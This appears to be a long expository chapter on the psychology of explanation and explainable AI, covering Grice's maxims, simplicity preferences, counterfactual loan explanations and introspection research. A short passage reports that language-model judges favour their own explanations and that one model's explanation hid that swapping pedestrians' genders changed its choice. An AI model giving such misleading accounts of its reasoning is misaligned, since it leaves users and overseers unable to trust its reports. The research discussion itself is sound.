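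One or two causes may be enough for someone who wants to understand a single decision, but not for someone who needs to predict the next one.

### Explaining as conversation

The rules of conversation that Hilton applied to explanations are four maxims described by the philosopher Paul Grice. For Maria's loan, they might mean the following:

- *Quality*: say only what you believe and have evidence for. The bank shouldn't mention the car loan unless someone has checked that it affected the decision.
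- *Quantity*: say as much as the listener needs, and no more. Maria knows that she has a car loan, but she may not know that it matters only because of the missed payments.
- *Relation*: be relevant. The bank's general lending policy is no help if she is asking about Ben.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly. "You already have a loan" is better than "adverse credit exposure".

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations to what the listener already knows. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to choose causes they thought this listener didn't know. An explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to what the speaker thinks was the main cause, which is a problem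 for any study that treats explanations as attributions.

Listeners also expect speakers to follow the maxims. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a later experiment, participants learned that the facts were a random selection, and the effect disappeared. The earlier participants had apparently assumed that nobody would mention the facts unless they mattered. A letter listing ten details of Maria's application could likewise make the two that matter seem less important.

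### Probabilities without causes

Suppose the bank tells Maria that its software refuses 90% of applicants like her. Even if this is true, it probably won't satisfy her. Miller compares this to telling a student who scored 50% in an exam that most students scored about 50%. The student would want to know why most students did so badly or, better still, what was wrong with their own exam paper.

The most certain cause can be a poor explanation. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, oxygen was certainly present, while the faulty seals were only a likely cause. The seals are still the better explanation because people take oxygen for granted in any fire.

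Software that learns from statistics complicates this finding, because a statistical pattern may have caused its output. Miller borrows an example about a bag that contains only red balls. The bag's contents explain why a person who reached into it took out a red ball, but not why that ball is red, since somebody must have painted it. Similarly, if past customers with Maria's record often failed to repay, that explains why the software refused her. It doesn't explain why those customers failed to repay or show that she would. The bank should make clear whether it is explaining the refusal or the customers' failure to repay.

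### How much evidence outweighs simplicity?

In a 1993 study by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people preferred explanations that covered more of the facts and needed fewer causes. For example, they rated explanations for why Cheryl had gained weight, was tired and felt nauseous. They preferred pregnancy, which would explain all three, to the combination of having stopped exercising, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They also preferred broad explanations to narrow ones such as the virus alone, which would explain only the nausea.

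*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) pointed out that these people may have chosen the more probable explanation. If the four conditions are independent and each has a 10% chance, Cheryl has a 10% chance of being pregnant but only a 0.1% chance of having the other three at once. Participants' own probability estimates were also higher for the simpler explanation in every story.

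Lombrozo invented a planet of 750 aliens to separate the effect of an explanation's simplicity from that of its probability. One alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases each cause a different one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

Another 144 students learned how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the others. If those two diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both (268 × 280 / 750), so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. Most students still chose the single disease. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens and had to judge for themselves how common each disease was. The table shows how many chose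 the single disease:

| Single disease compared with the pair | Expected from the probabilities | Students given numbers | Students shown aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths as likely | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The second column shows what would happen if the share of students choosing an explanation equalled its probability. The students given numbers did respond to the probabilities, but as if the single disease had started with an advantage of about four to one:

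$$\text{odds of choosing the single disease}\approx 4\times\frac{P(\text{single disease})}{P(\text{both other diseases})}$$

The pair therefore had to be about four times as likely before the students were evenly split. This estimate is rough because only 18 students saw each version, and its plausible range is 2.3 to 6 times. For students who saw the aliens, the estimate was closer to twice as likely.

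Trouble with arithmetic seems to have led few students to choose the single disease, since 69% calculated a joint probability correctly on a separate problem. But they may not have thought to calculate one for Treda. In a final experiment, Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, in a version where the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. When students were asked for the "most likely" explanation but not given the number, 46% still chose the single disease.

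### When simpler explanations are wrong

Preferring fewer causes makes sense when causes are rare and independent and nobody knows how rare they are. For example, a patient is then much less likely to have two rare diseases than one. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) adds that a simple explanation often fits the facts less well than a complex one, so it isn't always the better choice.

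The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes produce the effect. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that people strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda. The preference was only modest when two causes together produced a single effect, as with Maria's loan, and in a third kind of case people preferred the complex explanation.

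What counts as simple isn't obvious either. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes counting every cause in an explanation from counting only the causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose one explanation lists two causes, Maria's missed payments and her car loan. A longer one adds that she lost her job, so she missed the payments and needed the car to get to a new job. The longer explanation has three causes but leaves only the job loss unexplained, so it is simpler by the second count.

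Choosing a simple explanation can also distort people's beliefs about how common its cause is. Some of Lombrozo's students had seen individual aliens. Among them, those who chose the single disease when it was half as likely as the pair estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the correct figure was just under 7%. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases didn't differ significantly, so the first group wasn't just bad at estimating. Similarly, a doctor who wrongly settles on a simple diagnosis might overestimate how common that disease is and look for it too often in later patients.

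### Feeling that one understands

People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil published experiments on what they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding, then used it to rate how well they knew how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

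People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower once they had tried to explain it. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so this illusion isn't just general overconfidence. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the same illusion for devices in three studies with 607 participants.

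One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker. When they ask "how does this work?", they want to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves carry the sound. Learning the answer to this easier question may be enough to make them feel they understand the device.

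This is a problem for explainable AI, because many researchers test explanations by asking people whether they understood them. The philosopher Walton proposed that an explainer should check understanding by asking the listener a new question. The bank could ask Maria whether it would lend to her if she paid off the car. If she understood how the two causes combine, she will say yes.

### Trust without understanding

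In his survey, Miller suggested that if the goal is to gain people's trust, an explanation's simplicity may matter at least as much as how likely it is to be true. But a company could use this advice to make people trust software that doesn't deserve it.

There is evidence that explanations can make people more confident without helping them understand. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which the explanations contained no useful information. Participants still seemed to think they understood the software, and became too confident in their decisions. In other experiments, by Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, explanations didn't stop people from following wrong advice, and in some cases made them follow it more.

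Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust the software. A clear explanation may help them. To tell which effect an explanation has, researchers need to separate cases where the software is right from cases where it is wrong. If the explanation makes people agree with the software more often in both kinds of case, it has only made the software more persuasive.

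### What explainable AI took from psychology

Miller began his survey by complaining that AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the people who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what someone unfamiliar with it needs to hear. With Howe and Sonenberg, he had checked 17 papers on explainable AI from the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Four cited relevant research on how people explain things, one built a model on such research, and four tested their explanations on people. The sample was small, and the three researchers called it only illustrative.

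A much larger count suggests that little has changed. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) reported a study with people.

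That figure is probably too low, because a paper may report a user study without using any of those terms in its abstract. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues also cite, found user tests in about one in five. The true share could easily lie between the two figures, and most methods would still be untested on their intended users.

Some existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues describe studies that tested only whether an explanation was "explainable", or compared it with one containing obvious mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies. Of these, 81 had fewer than 100 participants, and only 34 reported how much their participants knew about AI. If the quality of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows, the results of the other 87 studies are hard to apply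 to other people.

Researchers also seem to have cited the psychology less than Miller hoped. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited his 2017 article with Howe and Sonenberg, and five of those 11 had no human evaluation. This count doesn't include citations of his longer survey. Researchers have turned some of the survey's findings into measures that need no human participants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites the survey to support keeping explanations short. A program can easily measure length, but a short explanation may leave out the cause the listener needed.

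### Evidence instead of recommendations

By 2023, Miller thought that better explanations of a recommendation wouldn't be enough. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, most explainable AI is like Bluster, because it gives reasons for the software's answer and against the alternatives. He calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*.

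At one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak support, since people may not like what helps them. In Buçinca's experiments, making people commit to an answer before they saw the software's advice slightly reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they liked this method least.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the measure compares how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

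$$\text{weight}=\ln\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{hypothesis false})}$$

Suppose a loan officer thinks Maria will repay. If 90% of customers who repaid had steady jobs, compared with 60% of those who didn't repay, her steady job has a weight of +0.41. If 20% of those who repaid had another loan, compared with 40% of those who didn't, her car loan has a weight of −0.69. The software shows both weights and leaves the decision to the officer.

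People who received evidence in this way made more accurate decisions than people who received either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They also relied less on the software. But they were slightly more likely than those given a recommendation to reject its help when it was right.

Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people have time to consider and must answer for. It would help the loan officer more than Maria, who has no decision to make but wants to know why the bank refused her. It is also of little use to a bank that processes thousands of small loans without an officer.

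### Language models as explainers and listeners

Language models used to judge explanations may favor their own. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models explained judgments about social bias and then ranked the explanations. Each tended to prefer its own, especially DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. These models are old now, but anyone who replaces human raters with a newer model should check it for the same preference.

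*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a better test, which is whether an explanation helps its reader predict what the explainer will do next. Other language models predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But a few explanations were badly misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, a model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, though its explanation implied it wouldn't. People might benefit more or less from the explanations than these language models did.

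Neither study tested whether models share people's preference for simple or broad explanations. Lombrozo's alien experiment would be a good test, with the diseases renamed in case a model has read about it. A model that multiplies the probabilities should choose the pair of diseases whenever it is more likely than the single disease. That would be the right diagnosis, but most of Lombrozo's students would have found it less satisfying when the pair was only twice as likely. To convince them, the model should probably tell them how many aliens have both diseases.

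## Counterfactual explanations of a machine's decisions

A bank that refuses Maria a loan can explain the refusal by telling her what would have got the loan approved. Counterfactual explanations like this became popular in explainable AI after *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) showed how a computer could produce them. In the paper's example, a bank tells a customer who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if the customer had earned £45,000.

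Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it if it was wrong, and get a better one next time. They argued that people can do all of this without learning how the software works, which also suits companies that want to keep their software secret.

### Searching for the nearest approval

The method treats an explanation as the result of a search. The software turns an applicant's details, $x$, into a score, $f(x)$. The search looks for altered details, $x'$, that would get the desired score, $y'$, while differing from $x$ as little as possible. It does this by minimising

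$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and $d$ is the distance between the altered details and the real ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. The computer finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then repeats the search with larger values until the score is close enough to the desired one.

Suppose Maria tries a second bank, whose software looks only at her income and her debt, both in thousands of dollars:

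$$\text{score} = 0.01\times\text{income} - 0.02\times\text{debt}$$

The software approves anyone who scores at least 0.3. Maria earns 40 and owes 10, so she scores 0.2.

Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's *median absolute deviation* and adding up the results. This deviation is the typical difference between a customer's value and the median value. If it is $10,000 for income and $4,000 for debt, a $10,000 change in income counts as much as a $4,000 change in debt.

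For Maria, the search raises her income and leaves her debt unchanged, because a given distance in income improves her score slightly more than the same distance in debt. With $\lambda$ at 100, it stops at an income of $45,000, which scores only 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 1,000 it reaches $49,500, and at 10,000 it reaches $49,950. The software would still refuse her at $49,950, so the bank has to round up, and can then tell Maria that she would have got the loan with an income of $50,000.

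A different measure of distance would have led to different advice. Each of these changes brings Maria's score to exactly 0.3:

| Change | Sum of the changes | Sum of their squares | Sum weighted by typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Debt from 10 to 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Income from 40 to 42 and debt from 10 to 6 | 6 | 20 | 1.20 |

Paying off debt has the smallest plain sum, doing a little of both has the smallest sum of squares, and a raise has the smallest weighted sum. None of the three measures reflects which change Maria could manage.

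### Few, plausible, feasible and varied changes

Minimizing a squared distance tends to spread a change over many features. Wachter and colleagues preferred to minimize the sum of absolute changes because this usually leaves most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter and easier to follow. But the shortest explanation may not be the best, since Maximilian Förster and colleagues found in 2020 that people preferred explanations that changed two or three features to those that changed only one.

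The altered details should also be possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When they used squared distances without adjusting for the variables' different scales, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student. In images, a similar search can change the software's classification by altering pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Such a change, called *adversarial*, is useless as an explanation despite being so small.

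Many later methods therefore keep the altered case similar to real ones, but this can also have a drawback. In 2022, Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues found that people learned an abstract task better from the counterfactuals closest to the original case than from ones designed to be plausible.

Feasibility is easier to add. If Maria can't expect a raise, engineers can hold her income constant during the search, which will then return a counterfactual in which she reduces her debt to $5,000. But leaving out unchangeable features may hide important information. In Wachter and colleagues' sample of five law students, the counterfactuals for both Black students included being white. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, which a student might well want to contest. However, an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule out an effect of race.

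Offering several explanations avoids some of these problems. The bank could tell Maria about both the raise and the debt, and let her choose. Wachter and colleagues suggest running the search from several random starting points and keeping the different answers it finds.

### Changing the file and changing the world

When the bank says that Maria would have got the loan with an income of $50,000, it describes what the software would do with a different number in her file. The search changes her income and holds her debt fixed, but in life the two can affect each other. If Maria takes a $50,000 job in another town and borrows $2,000 for a car to get there, her score will be 0.26 and the bank will refuse her again.

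Predicting such knock-on effects requires a causal model, which Wachter and colleagues left out because an accurate one is hard to build and to explain to customers. They accept that experts such as doctors deciding how to reduce a patient's risk may need one.

A change may also improve the decision without affecting the outcome the software is trying to predict. If Maria's brother lends her $5,000 off the record to pay off half her debt, the bank will approve her, but she will be no more able to repay than before. Wachter and colleagues trained a second network to predict diabetes, and one explanation of its predictions gave the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would be 0.51. A drug that brought her insulin to that level would change her score without necessarily changing her chance of getting diabetes.

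Customers can check their files for mistakes without a causal model. If the bank tells Maria it would have lent to her had she owed $5,000, and she does owe only $5,000, she has good reason to suspect her file is wrong. Wachter and colleagues give this use as one reason for treating the features as independent.

An explanation can also go out of date. It applies to the software that made the decision, and the bank may have replaced that software by the time Maria has paid off her debt.

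### Is the closest change the one people want?

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would reverse the decision. One set was closer by the usual measure. The other was closer when some features counted for more, using weights the researchers had picked. In a pilot study with 20 people and 20 such choices, people chose the first set 63.81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the usual measure predicted people's choices poorly, although it did better than the researchers' weights.

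The participants disagreed about what was hard to change. One would have moved from a private employer to a government job rather than borrow less. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people, using 25 choices each person made in a first interview. In a second interview, these people chose the option with the smaller distance under their own weights 80.2% of the time. If Maria finds changing her income three times as hard as changing her debt, the weighted distance for the raise increases from 1.00 to 3.00, and paying off debt becomes the better advice.

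People also had limits on how much change they considered realistic. One said that an income increase of more than 20% was unrealistic because it would mean changing jobs. People didn't care whether the bank rounded its figures, and chose rounded and exact amounts about equally often.

Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model. It first discards any option that goes beyond one of the person's limits, then picks the one that is closest by that person's weights. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%), but with so few choices, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 68% to 93%. The choices also came from the interviews that had inspired the model. In all 32 cases, both options were within the person's limits, so the test covered only the second stage. The model's accuracy isn't comparable with the 63.81% from the pilot, because the people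 and the choices were different.

Researchers who develop new methods for generating counterfactual explanations rarely interview people about them. They usually calculate metrics such as the number of changed features or the distance from the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with the ratings of 167 people. They rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on criteria such as whether they were plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

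Across all 85, only one metric correlated reliably with the combined rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). This metric compares how close the altered case is to real cases of its new class with how close it is to cases of other classes. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Models that combined several metrics did worse on average than predicting the mean rating every time.

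The pattern also differed by subject. For mushrooms, four metrics correlated negatively with some of the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. One of these metrics, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, had a positive correlation for obesity. For heart disease, no metric had any reliable correlations. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, and they don't mention reversing it. If they used the ratings as collected, both preferences would be the opposite of what they report.

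With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It may have missed weaker ones, but a metric with a weaker correlation would be a poor substitute for asking people. A more important limitation is that participants could not act on the explanations, since nobody can change a mushroom's smell. The results may therefore not apply to advice that people can act on, such as how to get a loan.

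### How people's own counterfactuals differ

Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that some counterfactuals help people more than others, and that developers should learn from the ones people create themselves. Wachter and colleagues' formula doesn't account for whether a feature is unusual, controllable or recent, although this affects what people change when they imagine a different outcome. The second bank's software records how much Maria owes, but not whether she has always owed that much or borrowed most of it last month for an emergency.

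In an earlier theory, Byrne also holds that people represent causal and counterfactual explanations differently. When people hear that the bank refused Maria because of her large debt, they think at first only of what happened, but when they hear that it would have lent to her if she had owed less, they think of both the refusal and the imagined approval. The counterfactual therefore gives people more to compare but takes more effort to process.

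Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built some of these human tendencies into explanations for smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control devices such as lamps and blinds. Their program discards changes that nobody can make, such as a change in the weather, if there are others. It then ranks the remaining options by how few changes they involve, how recent and unusual those changes are, and how much else they would alter in the building. In one example, Alice finds the living room lamp on when she wanted the room dark. The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, which is correct but doesn't help Alice if she wants to sit there in the dark.

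Trapp and colleagues recruited 17 people through personal contacts and showed them six puzzling scenes, such as a locked meeting room. For each scene, the participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation was clearly more popular. Participants found the wording of causal explanations clearer (an average rating of 4.24, compared with 2.94) but rated the content of the two about equally useful (3.53 and 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they could act on them. Both preferences make sense if counterfactuals take more effort but give people more useful information, though 17 participants are too few to confirm this.

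### Do counterfactuals help people predict a decision?

Most papers on counterfactual explanations have not tested them on people. A 2021 survey cited by Choudhury and colleagues covered 117 such papers, of which 36 included a user study. Only 25 papers tested the method they proposed, and only seven compared one method with another.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested the general idea with 127 people. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted them more. But they predicted the software's decisions equally well after seeing either kind.

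Two psychologists examined this gap further in four experiments published in 2023. Some participants saw an app's decisions about whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Others saw decisions about a much less familiar subject, whether chemicals were safe to handle. The experimenters converted the same cases from one subject to the other, for example by relabelling units of alcohol as pH.

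Each participant saw 16 decisions and rated how helpful the explanations were. A counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal one that she was under the limit because she drank little. The participants then judged 16 new cases without the app. The table shows how often their answers agreed with the app's, where guessing would give 50%:

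| Participants | What they did in the new cases | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Predicted the app's decision | 66% | 56% |
| 173 | Decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical | 63% | 57% |
| 184 | Predicted the decision of an app that had always been wrong | 42% | 52% |
| 186 | Made their own decision after using an app that had always been wrong | 43% | 53% |

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactuals. This was true of both the familiar and the unfamiliar subject. Everyone received an explanation, so the results don't show how much either kind taught people. Only 56% of predictions about chemicals were correct, so people can't have learned much about that subject.

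When people made their own decisions, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often overall. But counterfactuals worked better only when the right answer was "safe", while causal explanations worked better when it was "dangerous". In both cases, the explanation that mentioned the danger was more useful.

In the last two experiments, the app's decisions and explanations were all wrong, and the kind of explanation made no difference. People who knew something about alcohol disagreed with the app more often than not, so they apparently relied on their own knowledge. They had little knowledge of chemicals to rely on, and their answers about them were close to guessing.

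### Better or worse than what happened

A counterfactual can describe an outcome that is better than the real one (*upward*) or worse (*downward*). In 2023, Kuhl and colleagues compared the two in a study of 161 people who had to learn how an automated system worked. People did better with upward counterfactuals than with downward ones, and knew more about the system afterwards. A mixture of both kinds helped more than downward counterfactuals alone or no explanation.

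Kuhl and colleagues compared upward counterfactuals with downward ones, not with causal explanations, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about danger. In that finding, a causal explanation worked better for drivers over the limit than an upward counterfactual about how they could have been under it. The aims also differed, because a driver mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that an explanation works best when its direction fits the task. Maria wants a better decision from the bank, so an upward counterfactual seems right for her.

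### A range instead of one number

If the bank mentions only an income of $50,000, Maria may wonder whether $52,000 would also do. An *interval* counterfactual gives a range of values that would change the result. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of AI. One group got no explanations, and another got scores for how much each feature had affected the AI's price. The other two groups got counterfactuals showing what would have made the AI's price about €50,000 lower, one group with single values and the other with ranges. A single value might be a living area of 95 square metres, and a range might be 90 to 100.

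The participants did three things:

1. For 20 houses, they saw the AI's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations.
2. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the true price and the AI's price without seeing either. The four groups did about equally well.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the information about the house.

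Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other two. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation and single values narrowly missed significance, but this is weak evidence that ranges are better than single values.

It is also doubtful that the ranges improved people's understanding of the AI. If they had, the group with ranges should have predicted the AI's prices better in the second task, but it didn't. In the first task, the AI's price was on the screen, so that group may have done better just by staying closer to it. Relying on the AI was sensible in this study, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the study didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether ranges would also lead people to rely on an inaccurate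 AI.

### Acting without understanding

These findings count against using counterfactuals to teach people how a system works in general. A driver who has to judge when to trust an app, or an official who oversees a bank's software, needs to predict decisions in new cases, and counterfactuals have not been shown to help with this more than plain "because" explanations. An official who suspects discrimination would do better to analyse thousands of decisions, and Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend statistics over individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

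Maria only wants to know one thing about one decision, and a counterfactual can reliably tell her that. The bank can enter the altered details into its software and check that it approves them, so the explanation is faithful within its limited scope. Few other explanations are so easy to check. Maria can also act on it, by paying off $5,000, without understanding the formula.

The applicant doesn't need access to the software, but whoever produces the explanation often does. Wachter and colleagues used the kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. It calculates how small changes in the input affect the score, which normally requires the network's internal weights. Choudhury and colleagues traced paths through a decision tree. An outsider could search for an explanation by submitting many altered applications, but a bank might not allow it. So in practice customers depend on the bank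 to choose the explanation, and it could choose one that leads them to borrow less or that omits a feature it would rather not discuss.

A more useful test would follow customers whom a bank has refused a loan, and check whether those who received a counterfactual changed their circumstances, got a loan and repaid it. Asking customers which explanations they like would not reveal this. None of these studies ran such a test, although a bank already has most of the records needed for one.

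## How people and language models explain their own behaviour

A bank can check a counterfactual explanation by running its software again with one detail changed. But if Maria says she took her job because of the short commute, we can't rerun her decision with a longer commute. We usually believe her because we assume that people know why they do things. Psychologists have questioned that assumption since the 1960s. Language models will also give a reason for almost any answer, and researchers now ask whether those reasons are accurate.

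### Working out one's own attitudes

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they did and in what circumstances. His *self-perception theory* applies mainly when a person's feelings are weak or unclear. Suppose someone asks Maria whether she likes training days. If she remembers signing up for three of them, she may conclude that she does, but she can't infer this from her attendance if her manager sent her to all three.

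In 1970, Bem and McConnell tested whether people notice their attitudes changing. They used a standard experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion and, if they think they chose to write it, move towards the essay's position. The participants' opinions shifted as usual, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. A control group remembered its old opinions accurately. This fits Bem's theory, since people who infer an attitude from their latest behaviour would not feel it change. But the participants could also have changed their minds in some other way and then forgotten their old opinions.

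### Reasons that anyone could have given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) questioned whether people know the reasons for their behaviour, as well as their attitudes. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

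In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the related pair raised the share of students who gave the target word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave a target word would probably have given it anyway, although the experiment can't identify which students these were.

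Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by asking themselves what usually causes that kind of response and giving the most plausible answer, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may have consulted only a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that her worst enemies weren't there. Such an explanation is correct only when the theory happens to fit the case.

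If that is right, an outsider with the same theory should do equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge her in four ways. Different readers saw different versions of the file, which might or might not mention, for example, that she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how much each of five such facts had affected their judgments. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how the same facts would affect someone. The correlations were:

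| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' estimates and actual effects | Readers' estimates and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but observers knew it just as well (0.98). For the other three judgments, readers and observers mostly made the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct explanation shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

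### Objections

Each of those correlations is calculated from averages for only five facts. Averaging also hides what individuals know about their own reasons. One reader may have liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee and another less, and both may have known how it affected them. Critics who reanalysed the experiment argued that it used the wrong statistical tests and that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

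Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that participants may have responded to hints about what the experimenters expected. They also rejected the comparison with observers as evidence, because two people can give the same answer, one by remembering and the other by guessing. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

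*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process and not part of it. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and chooses the last because it feels softest. She may describe her decision accurately without knowing why that pair felt softest. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but such a description leaves out much of what people want from an explanation. An employer who asks why a manager rejected an applicant wants to know whether the applicant's accent influenced the decision, even if the manager was unaware of it.

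The best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Americans made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. People then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

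Other people saw all of one person's choices and earned more money the better they guessed that person's weights. Their correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, but they may have done so without observing their own decisions. Maria, for example, could know that she hates traffic from years of complaining about it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that this kind of inference is difficult to rule out completely.

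The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked only about features that anyone would consider when renting a home. They didn't ask whether people favoured the home on the right. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they considered, but to miss influences they would never think of as reasons.

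### Explaining a choice one didn't make

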